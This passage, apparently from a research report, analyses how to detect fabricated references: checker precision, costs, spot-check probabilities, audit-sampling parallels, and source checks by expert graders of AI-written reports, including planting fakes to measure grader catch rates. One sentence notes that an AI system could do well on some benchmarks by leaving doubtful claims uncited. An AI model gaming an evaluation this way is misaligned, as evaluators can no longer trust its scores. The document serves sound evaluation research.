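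The checkers tested above would be less precise at realistic rates of false references. *CiteAudit*'s own system had a precision of 75% on the natural errors, but 14% of the references in that set were false. If 0.3% were false, its precision would be about 5%. In Li and colleagues' test, CiteTracer caught more fakes than Claude Opus 4.7. At the 0.3% rate, CiteTracer would miss almost none of the 120 fakes and Opus 4.7 would miss about 24, but CiteTracer's precision would be about 4%, compared with 11% for Opus 4.7. A conference with few people to check flags might reasonably prefer Opus 4.7.

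Running a second checker on the flagged references would help. If it had the same error rates as the checker in the example and its mistakes were independent of that checker's, about 97 of the 108 flagged fakes and 16 of the 798 false alarms would still be flagged, for a precision of 86%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a report that one database lacks is often missing from the others. A second checker that uses different sources, or a person who searches the publisher's site, would add more than a second program that queries the same databases.

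### What checking costs

Running the software is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper when they scanned a whole conference, so scanning the 1,000 papers in the example would cost about $40. *CiteAudit* puts GPTZero's price at roughly $70 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If each reference takes about 60 tokens, checking 40,000 references would cost about $170, though scanning whole papers would cost more.

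Speed is not a serious obstacle either. *CiteAudit*'s system checks ten references in 11 seconds, and GPT-5.2 takes 47 to 49 seconds. CiteTracer processes about one reference every two seconds, so it would finish the 40,000 in under a day if the databases didn't limit its requests.

Most of the work is checking the flagged references by hand. In the example, someone has to examine 906 flagged references to confirm 108 fakes, which takes about 75 hours at five minutes each. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' assistants, who checked each flag at least twice, it would take roughly 900 hours, assuming they worked full time. The true figure is probably in between, because the flags those assistants checked were mostly difficult cases.

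Some references take much longer than five minutes to check. Xu and colleagues looked for "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference on operating systems. After the usual searches failed, they went through the complete proceedings to confirm that it wasn't there.

Kim and colleagues tested cheaper, small models that researchers can run on their own computers. The smaller of these flagged more than 95% of all references, so someone would still have to check nearly the whole list by hand.

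Organisers can't skip checking the flags, because a flag is in effect an accusation against a named author. Kim and colleagues say that people should confirm each one before anyone acts on it, as do Li and colleagues. Authors could clear false alarms much faster than organisers, since they should have the cited works at hand and know which ones they meant to cite.

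## How many references a spot check must cover

Software can look up every reference, but a reviewer working by hand usually does a *spot check*, looking up only a few. If the reviewer picks these at random, a short formula uses the length of the list, the number of fakes in it and the number of lookups to give the chance of finding a fake.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a text has $N$ references, $K$ of them are fabricated, and a reviewer looks up $n$ at random. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ ways to pick $n$ references from $N$, and $\binom{N-K}{n}$ of them contain no fakes. Every pick is equally likely, so the chance that the sample includes at least one fake is

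$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Suppose a paper has 40 references, about the average in the conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited, and two are fake. If a reviewer picks five at random, the first is real with probability 38/40, the second with probability 37/39 if the first was real, and so on. The chance that all five are real is 76.3%, so the reviewer has a 23.7% chance of picking at least one fake.

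| Fakes among 40 references | 5 lookups | 10 lookups | 20 lookups | Lookups needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 38 |
| 2 | 23.7% | 44.2% | 75.6% | 31 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 18 |
| 10 | 78.3% | 96.5% | over 99.9% | 10 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fake they look up. Even so, a spot check rarely exposes a paper with only one or two fakes. Most affected papers have no more than that, and in Xu and colleagues' audit, nearly nine in ten had a single untraceable or altered reference. Spot checks work much better on text with many fakes, such as a reference list that a model wrote from memory, where 10 fakes in 40 references would not be unusual.

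A fixed number of lookups also becomes less effective as lists get longer. With two fakes among 100 references, five lookups have a 9.8% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer would need 78 lookups to reach 95%. That is about the same share as 31 out of 40. If a list has only one or two fakes, a reviewer who wants a 95% chance of catching one has to check most of the references, however long the list is.

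Even if 17 of a paper's 40 references were fake, a reviewer who checked five at random would find no fakes about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore decent evidence that a model didn't invent half the list, but almost no evidence that every reference is real.

### When the lookup can fail

A reviewer may look up a fake and accept it, for example because its link opens a real paper. Let $s$ be the probability that the reviewer recognises a fake after looking it up. If the sample contains $k$ fakes and the reviewer judges each one independently, they miss all of them with probability $(1-s)^k$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives

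$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,(1-s)^k$$

With a single fake, this reduces to $s\,n/N$, the chance of picking the fake reference times the chance of exposing it, which are the first two steps to a catch. For example, if $s$ is 0.9, the chances for five lookups fall from 12.5% to 11.3% with one fake, from 23.7% to 21.5% with two, and from 78.3% to 73.9% with ten. If $s$ is only 0.5, they fall to 6.3%, 12.2% and 49.5%.

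Checking more references can't fully make up for a low $s$. A reviewer who checks all 40 references but recognises only half of the fakes will still miss a lone fake half the time. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, also distinguishes between the risk that a sample differs from the whole and the risk that an auditor fails to recognise an error in a document they have examined.

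There is a little evidence on $s$ for lookups done by a chatbot. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, assembled 100 citations from student dissertations, 20 of which they had deliberately falsified. Of those 20, 10 were nonexistent references and 10 were altered ones. They asked two chatbots to search the main databases for each citation and report whether it existed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 nonexistent references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine and missed one whose title closely resembled a real paper's.

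Ten fakes are too few to estimate $s$ precisely. A tool that catches only three quarters of fakes would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. Ali and Elawady also don't report how many of the 80 sound references the chatbots wrongly flagged, which an examiner would need to know.

### Several reviewers

If four reviewers independently look up five random references each, and one of the 40 is fake, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

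$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^4 = 41\%$$

With three reviewers, the chance is 33%, and with five it is 49%.

If all four reviewers check the same five references, the chance stays at 12.5%, the same as for one reviewer. The extra reviewers would help somewhat if lookups were unreliable, since one might recognise a fake that another had accepted. Real reviewers are probably closer to this case than to the independent one, because they say they concentrate on the references that matter most to the argument. A fake in a background paragraph could have almost no chance of being checked, however many reviewers there are.

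Dividing the list would work better. Four reviewers who take five different references each would find the single fake half the time. If they took ten each, they would check the whole list, and at 30 seconds per search each person would spend five minutes. An editor would have to assign the shares, since reviewers usually work separately.

### Random and targeted samples

A reviewer can also choose which references to check. Key references are worth checking because a fake one does more damage, whether or not they are more likely to be fake. Recent papers and works from obscure venues are also good choices, since language models fabricate a larger share of such citations.

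Checking only one group of references helps if the group contains a larger share of the fakes than of all the references. Suppose 15 of the 40 references (37.5%) are from the last three years, one reference is fake, and the reviewer checks five of the 15 at random. If there is an 80% chance that the fake is recent, the reviewer will find it with probability 0.8 × 5/15, or 27%, about twice the 12.5% for a random sample of five from the whole list. If that chance were below 37.5%, sampling the whole list would work better.

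The evidence for focusing on recent references is fairly good, though it comes mostly from references that models wrote on request, before any author had removed some of them. The case for focusing on obscure venues is weaker. Models often attribute invented papers to prestigious venues, and Ansari's examples include a fake paper from CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, and another from ICASSP, a large signal-processing conference. A reviewer who looked up only papers from unfamiliar venues would have skipped both. Databases also cover obscure venues less well, so more of those lookups would be inconclusive.

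#### What each sample estimates

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of the whole list that is fabricated. On average, $n$ sampled references contain $nK/N$ fakes, a share of $K/N$, which is the same as in the full list. A targeted sample estimates the share only within the group it came from. If two of the 15 recent references are fake and none of the older ones are, a reviewer who samples only recent papers will find a rate of 13% on average, while the rate for the whole list is 5%.

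Under *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, auditors may pick out items that are important, suspicious or unusually risky, but they can't project the results to the remaining items. If a sample is meant to represent the whole, every item must have a chance of being selected.

A reviewer can combine the two methods. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they won't accept the risk of sampling, and to sample from the rest. A reviewer could likewise check all five key references and a random five of the other 35. If the key references are real and one of the random five is fake, the estimate for the list is 35 × 1/5, or seven fakes.

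Checking five random references gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate of a paper's fabrication rate, because the result can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Spot checks are more useful to a journal that pools them across papers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its references are fabricated, a journal would need to check about 1,000 random references, such as five from each of 200 papers, and find no fakes. It would need somewhat more in practice because fakes tend to cluster in the same papers.

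Anyone who reports a spot check should say how many references they looked up and how they chose them, because random and targeted samples estimate different things. "I checked the references" could mean five random lookups or the five papers the reviewer already knew. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, has criticised audit firms for not recording well enough how they decide on sample sizes.

### One confirmed fake triggers a full check

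Checking five of 40 references finds 12.5% of the fakes on average, whether there is one fake or ten. With ten fakes, the reviewer has a 78.3% chance of finding at least one but finds an average of only 1.25. That first find is much more useful under an escalation rule, where someone checks all the other references once a reviewer confirms that one is fabricated.

With this rule and perfect lookups, the expected catch rate equals the chance that the spot check finds at least one fake. The rule raises the expected catch rate from 12.5% to 78.3% for a list with ten fakes and to 23.7% for a list with two. It makes no difference for a list with one.

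The 100 fakes that GPTZero listed from NeurIPS 2025 give a more realistic mix, since 92% of the affected papers had one or two. If each paper had 40 references and reviewers had looked up a random five, they would have found a fake in about 11 of the affected papers. Those lookups alone would have caught 12 or 13 of the 100 fakes. Checking every reference in a paper once a fake turned up would have raised the total to about 34, with a third of those coming from the single paper that had 13 fakes.

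Full checks of the 11 papers would add fewer than 400 lookups to the about 24,200 needed to check five references in each of the 4,841 papers that GPTZero scanned. These figures are illustrative, but the reason for the gain applies generally. A random sample of references is more likely to include a fake when a paper has many, so the full checks go mostly to the papers that need them.

#### Why the fake has to be confirmed

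The rule would require much more work if any failed lookup triggered a full check. If reviewers failed to find 2% of real references, about one in ten clean papers would have at least one failure among its five lookups. At NeurIPS, that would mean full checks of about 460 clean papers.

Minor errors would be an even worse trigger for a full check. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked all 114 references in one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery. He could trace 106 of them, and 29 of those had errors, most often in the co-authors' names. At that rate, five lookups would turn up at least one error about 80% of the time, so most papers would get a full check. He could not verify the remaining eight references, which were mostly to textbooks and similar publications. This was long before chatbots, so a reviewer who can't find a textbook should ask the author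 for a copy of the relevant page before calling the reference fake.

Election officials use a similar rule in *risk-limiting audits*. They compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and keep enlarging the sample until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Enlarging the sample gradually makes sense with millions of ballots, but with 35 references left, it is simpler to check them all.

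A reviewer who confirms a fake may also need to do more than look up references. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the cause of an error as well as its size, and notes that discovering fraud ordinarily has broader implications than discovering a mistake. An invented reference doesn't prove fraud, but it shows that the author didn't open that source. The reviewer then has reason to ask whether the author read the others, and can't find out just by confirming that they exist.

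### How auditors and journals use samples

Auditors use discovery sampling to try to find at least one instance of something rare. AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* explains that they set a maximum acceptable error rate and a confidence level, then work out how many items to examine. If the sample contains no errors, they assume that the true rate is below the maximum.

In a PCAOB example, the maximum acceptable error rate is 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, but one who finds two or more may not. If 5% of a large set of records had errors, a random sample of 60 would include none of them only 4.6% of the time.

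A reference list is much shorter than a company's accounts. PCAOB notes that the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless it is very small, as it is in a list of 40 references. If 5% of those references are fake, the list contains two fakes, and a reviewer must look up 31 references to have 95% confidence of catching at least one. Checking the remaining nine takes less than five minutes.

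Second, auditors accept some errors as long as they don't materially change the accounts, whereas a conference such as ICLR rejects a paper for one hallucinated reference. A sample can show that errors are below a tolerable rate, but it is a poor way to enforce a tolerance of zero. PCAOB says auditors might examine every item when, for example, software can carry out the procedure effectively on the whole set. Checking whether references exist fits that description reasonably well, provided that people confirm the references the software flags.

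#### Spot checks as a deterrent

*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* (2026) proposes that journals make a few spot checks after provisionally accepting a paper. Editors would choose partly at random and partly by risk, for instance when a paper has an unusually long reference list or makes claims that would be embarrassing if unsupported. They would check whether each cited work exists and supports the claim. The aim is to make submitting invented citations riskier, so the checks could be useful even if they missed most of the fakes.

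If a journal spot-checked five references in one of every five papers, an author with ten fakes among 40 references would have a 16% chance of being caught, and an author with one fake among 40 would have a 2.5% chance. The checks might deter authors who copy whole lists from a chatbot. They may have little effect on a careless author with one bad reference, who usually doesn't know it is there.

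#### Sampling for support checks

Sampling makes more sense for checking whether sources support the claims that cite them, because reading a source takes far longer than looking it up. Ali and Elawady suggest that dissertation examiners check that every reference exists and that its details are correct, then read only a sample of the sources, prioritizing those cited for the dissertation's central claims.

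Unsupported citations are also common enough that a sample can include some. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, a 2015 review, cites a study of 306 references in ecology, 7.2% of which did not support the statement they were cited for. At that rate, a list of 40 would contain about three. A reviewer who read five at random would have a 34% chance of finding at least one, and would need to read 25 to have a 95% chance.

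## Checking sources when experts grade AI-written work

AI companies and researchers pay experts to grade long answers from language models. The grades influence which models people consider best and how developers train new ones. These graders have more time to check sources than peer reviewers, because checking is part of a paid job and they often spend an hour or more on one task. But evaluations differ in whether they ask graders to open the sources.

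### What graders do with sources

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared models from OpenAI and several other developers with human professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Experts from the same occupation saw the request, any accompanying files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked with written reasons. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, or $86 of their time at median wages. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement.

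The description of the grading includes no step for looking up cited works, so a grader could follow the procedure without checking them, though a careful lawyer might check anyway. Sources also matter less in many of these tasks, since about two thirds of the tasks came with files to work from. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate the experts, but it can't look up references because it has no internet access.

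For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people with training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. Each wrote questions and then judged AI answers to them. For each sentence, the experts rated whether the evidence supported it, whether it was correct and whether the source was reliable. If the system gave only a link, they had to open it. If it also gave a passage, they judged support from the passage alone.

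Experts spent an average of 14 minutes on each answer, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence, including the time to rewrite faulty sentences. The researchers reviewed the labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, and for most types of label they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time. The researchers seem to have seen the experts' labels first, which tends to raise agreement.

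Even under these rules, some invented sources didn't count as failures, because an expert could mark support as "not applicable" when a link was broken. GPT-4 without search gave so many broken links that the researchers used more answers from other systems.

In *OpenScholar* (2024), a test of literature questions, experts rated the answers for relevance, coverage, organisation and usefulness. Software, rather than the experts, scored whether the citations supported the statements, so the experts' ratings can't be used to check the citation scores. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes the same problem across the field, where many benchmarks check automated content scores against experts but leave citation scores unchecked.

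#### Deep-research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 benchmarks for research reports whose designers compared automated scores with experts' judgements. Where the designers gave a percentage, experts agreed with each other on which report was better 55% to 84% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two reports would agree about half the time. The lowest figure, 55%, comes from Hwang and colleagues' own study, in which five experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports on the same question.

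In a separate task, the same experts picked five to eight claims central to a report and checked them against the evidence the system had cited. Few of the other evaluations come as close to testing whether key references support the claims they are cited for. The automated version of the check is weaker because the judging model can award half credit when it has only a source's title, so an invented paper with a suitable title might earn points.

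In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three PhD-level annotators rated each report from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality, but did not rate its sources separately. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a language model scored how well sources supported the claims on a scale from 0 to 2, and its scores differed from the experts' by 0.29 on average. *DEER* (2025) points out that some benchmarks check only claims that have a citation. A system could do well on those benchmarks by leaving its doubtful claims uncited.

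### Do citations raise ratings?

Graders who don't open the sources may still reward an answer for having them. The largest study of this is *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a website where people put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks, then fitted a statistical model to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer, such as its length, is associated with winning.

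Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, an answer that is otherwise equal but has one standard deviation more citations wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.209}} = 55\%$$

The researchers also had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Users seem to have rewarded an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one.

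Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove citations caused the votes. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of both kinds, and users also preferred longer answers. The voters were ordinary users asking their own questions, so the result may not apply to experts.

Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, the number of citations mattered less than in Search Arena, and voters clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons from 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more diverse citations was 1.8 points more likely.

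Hou and colleagues measured diversity as $-\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3, and so does one that cites the same eight papers twice each. When diversity is held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeats, so the researchers grading the answers may have disliked seeing the same papers repeated.

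Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, who penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. The annotators in both datasets could open the cited works, but nobody recorded how often they did. The PhD-level annotators could spot a mismatch without opening anything, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked the sources.

There is also evidence that citations sway experts. In votes on AI-written literature reviews, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" when one answer had many more than the other. Reviews that discussed fewer, more important works often lost. Hou and colleagues tested four language models as judges, none of which could open a source, and found that they favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did. An answer with one standard deviation more citation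 diversity was 5 to 8 points more likely to win when the models judged, and 1.8 points more likely when people did.

Answers with very bad sourcing can also be judged useful. In ExpertQA, experts rated 87% to 89% of the answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory as useful, compared with 73% to 80% for systems that searched first. Yet the pages GPT-4 cited from memory were completely unrelated to the claim more than 60% of the time. In OpenScholar's tests, a small Llama 3 model without search scored zero for citation accuracy, but an automated judge gave its answers 3.79 out of 5 for content, compared with 4.12 for the version with search and citation checking.

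### Real sources that don't support the claim

Checking only that cited works exist would miss most of the bad citations in recent AI answers, because the works are real. In ExpertQA, about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked full support from their evidence. Those systems date from 2023, but in Fan and colleagues' test, newer models with search still went beyond the cited source several times as often as they gave a faulty reference.

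People also cite works that don't support their claims, though probably less often. In the ecology study mentioned earlier, 7.2% of references had this problem. The gap between 7% and 30% or more is partly due to differences in strictness. ExpertQA grouped partly supported claims with unsupported ones, while an ecologist reading a colleague's paper might accept a loose paraphrase.

Experts asked to check claims may still miss the false ones. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to verify claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists wrote the research questions themselves, in areas where they had published, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew. The researchers had made four in five of these false by inserting an error such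 as an invented reference, a misattributed citation or an overstated finding. The specialists knew the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them.

They got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. This figure mixes true and false claims, so it isn't the share of errors they noticed, but it does limit what that share could be. Let $x$ be the share of false claims they rejected and $y$ the share of true claims they accepted. Then

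$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.608$$

If the experts accepted every true claim, they rejected 51% of the false ones. If they rejected every true claim, which is very unlikely, they rejected 76% of the false ones. Their real performance was probably near the lower end, so they probably missed nearly half of the errors. This assumes that any verdict other than "supported" counted as a rejection. Huang and colleagues' result combines invented references with other errors, so it doesn't show how often the experts caught the invented ones.

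Experts did much better when they had someone else's evidence to judge. In later rounds, fact-checking agents submitted evidence whenever they disagreed with the existing label, and the experts decided which side was right. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% after four rounds. Some of that gain came from the agents becoming more capable with each round.

### A procedure for graders

These results suggest that software could do the searching and experts could judge what it finds. Some evidence supports each step below, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

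#### Software looks up every reference

Spot checks usually miss a single fabricated reference. Software can look up a whole list for a few cents, and the best tools catch more than nine in ten fabricated references. Automated checking is the best-tested step, but most of the tests used academic references. AI-written reports also cite company pages, news articles and government documents, which cause many false alarms. The software should also report dead links for someone to follow up, so that an invented web address isn't marked "not applicable".

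#### A person confirms each flag

About half of the flags from the best free checkers were wrong in Badalova and Mayr's small test, so an unconfirmed flag shouldn't lower a grade. The person who confirms flags needn't be an expert in the subject. ICLR had at least three people look at each flagged paper before rejecting it. A grading project could probably manage with one, since a mistake would lower a model's score, not lead to an author being accused of misconduct, but no one has measured how often one person working quickly would wrongly confirm or dismiss a flag.

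#### The expert reads the passages behind key references

The expert should list the report's main claims before looking at the citations. Otherwise, a central claim without a citation could escape the check. Five to eight claims is a workable number, since Hwang and colleagues' graders managed it. If 30% of a report's claims lack support and the expert reads the sources for six of them, the chance of finding at least one unsupported claim is

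$$1 - 0.7^6 = 88\%$$

This assumes the expert judges every passage correctly, which the DeepFact result makes doubtful. Requiring the AI system to supply the passage it relied on would help, because finding the relevant passage was the second most common obstacle among the reviewers Fang and colleagues surveyed.

Those reviewers wanted AI to do less of the checking on citations of methods and theories than on background citations, which fits this division of work. Researchers have used this step in evaluations, but they haven't compared it with other ways of choosing claims.

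#### Planted fakes measure what graders miss

Researchers can insert a fabricated reference into some of the reports and count how often graders report it. Without this test, when graders report no fabricated references, researchers can't tell whether the reports contained none or the graders didn't check for them.

If citation-checking software flags a planted fake reference before the grader finds it, the test measures only whether the grader confirms the flag. To measure the grader's own catch rate, researchers have to hide the flag for that reference. They should also plant some unsupported citations by replacing a key reference with a real paper on the same subject that doesn't back the claim. Software that only looks up references would pass these citations, so they test whether the grader read the source.

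Planting fabricated citations to test graders needn't waste much grading time. If a report needs grading anyway and the planted citation changes only a background reference, the grade for the report's content is still usable. But it takes many planted citations to measure one person. If a grader reports 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted citations shared among ten graders, the margin of error for the group is about 10 points. Most projects could therefore estimate the group's catch rate, but identify only the very worst individual graders.

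Researchers can also use a measured catch rate to estimate how many fakes graders missed. If graders found 12 natural fakes in 100 reports and caught 60% of the planted ones, the reports probably contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 natural fakes. This works only if the planted fakes are as hard to spot as the natural ones. Researchers could make that more likely by planting confirmed fakes from earlier reports on the same subject.

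Huang and colleagues found that hidden test claims can show how much experts miss. Apparently no one has published the share of fabricated references that experts caught in an evaluation they graded.

#### Sources get their own score

A single grade combines the quality of the sources with everything else, and a system can do well on one and poorly on the other, as GPT-4 did in ExpertQA. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a similar reversal for AI-written surveys of research. OpenAI's Deep Research scored higher than another system on content, 4.42 to 4.20 out of 5, but lower, 1.97 to 3.19 out of 10, when a model had to answer detailed questions using only the survey.

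The source score could list the number of fabricated and altered references, the share of checked key claims that their sources supported, and the number of claims the grader couldn't check. Experts should probably grade the content before they see these results. One of Fang and colleagues' interviewees said that finding a citation mistake would change his perception of a paper, and a grader who has just confirmed a fake reference might mark down good analysis too.

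Graders can't completely separate a report's quality from its sourcing. A report whose main recommendation depends on an invented trial isn't good, because that recommendation has no basis. Graders should therefore give one overall judgement before seeing the results of the source check and another afterwards. Comparing the two would show how much the sources mattered. Evaluations already report separate scores for quality and sourcing, but whether grading in this order reduces the spillover between them is untested.

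### One report from start to finish

Suppose a deep-research agent writes a report with 40 references, two of them fabricated. The checker flags both, along with three of the 38 real ones, a false alarm rate close to that of the best checker in Li and colleagues' test. An assistant spends five minutes on each flagged reference and confirms that two are fabricated, both cited in background passages.

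The expert first grades the content 7 out of 10, then checks the sources for six key claims, spending eight minutes on each claim. Four claims are supported, one is stronger than its source justifies, and one cites a source behind a paywall.

The table uses about $47 an hour for the expert, based on GDPval's median wages, and $15 an hour for the assistant, which is ExpertQA's rate. The minutes are assumptions.

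| Step | Who | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 40 references | Software | 1 to 2 | $0.04 |
| Examine five flags | Assistant | 25 | $6 |
| Read sources for six key claims | Expert | 48 | $38 |
| Record the results | Expert | 5 | $4 |
| Total | | about 80 | $48 |

The report's record would then show a content score of 7 out of 10, two fabricated references out of 40, support for four of the five key claims with readable sources, and one key claim unchecked. A reader who saw only the content score would not know the results of the source checks. The software has already looked up every reference, so the two confirmed fakes don't call for more lookups, but they are a good reason to read the sources for a few more claims.

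If grading the content takes as long as a GDPval comparison, the source check raises the cost from $86 to $134. Comparing two AI-written reports would require two source checks, which would more than double the original cost. The wages are probably too low, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts were more experienced than the median worker.

### Objections

#### Time

A project with a fixed budget would grade about a third fewer reports at $134 each than at $86, and evaluations need many reports to tell similar models apart. Eight minutes per claim could also be far too low, since Huang and colleagues say that verifying a single difficult claim can take hours.

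A project could look up the references and confirm the flags for every report, which costs about $6 per report in the example, and have experts read the key sources in only a random third. That would add about $20 per report on average. The published source scores would be less precise but still unbiased, as long as the graders didn't choose which reports to check.

#### Paywalls

Restricted access was a common obstacle for the reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey. Graders working from home for a contractor may have even less access than academics, who usually have a university library. Evaluators could pay for access to a field's main journals, or require the AI system to supply the relevant passage, as some systems in ExpertQA did.

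A supplied passage could be invented, or real but misleading without its context, so someone should check at least some passages against the original. When that isn't possible, the grader should mark the claim as unchecked. Counting it as supported would favour systems that cite paywalled papers, and counting it as unsupported would push systems towards open sources whether or not they are better.

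#### Graders who hunt for plants

Once graders know about the planted fakes, they may spend their time searching for fakes and read the report less carefully. They may also check citations more diligently, so the measured catch rate would be higher than in an evaluation without plants. The organisers want some of this extra checking. But a grader who learns what plants look like, for example that they always have generic author names, could catch every plant and still miss the fakes the AI invented.

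Organisers can keep planted errors rare, vary them, and track how often graders reject sound references. In the DeepFact study, where four in five hidden claims were false, a grader who marked everything as unsupported would have scored 80%, well above the real experts. A test with mostly sound references and a penalty for rejecting them would keep that strategy from scoring well.

The DeepFact specialists were warned about the tests and had a financial incentive, but they got only 60.8% of the planted claims right, which suggests that knowing about the tests doesn't make people catch everything. After the main round, Huang and colleagues showed them the planted claims and asked them to confirm that the answers were right. Other projects could do the same, because a planted claim may turn out to match a real paper, and a grader who searched carefully shouldn't lose marks for finding that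 paper.
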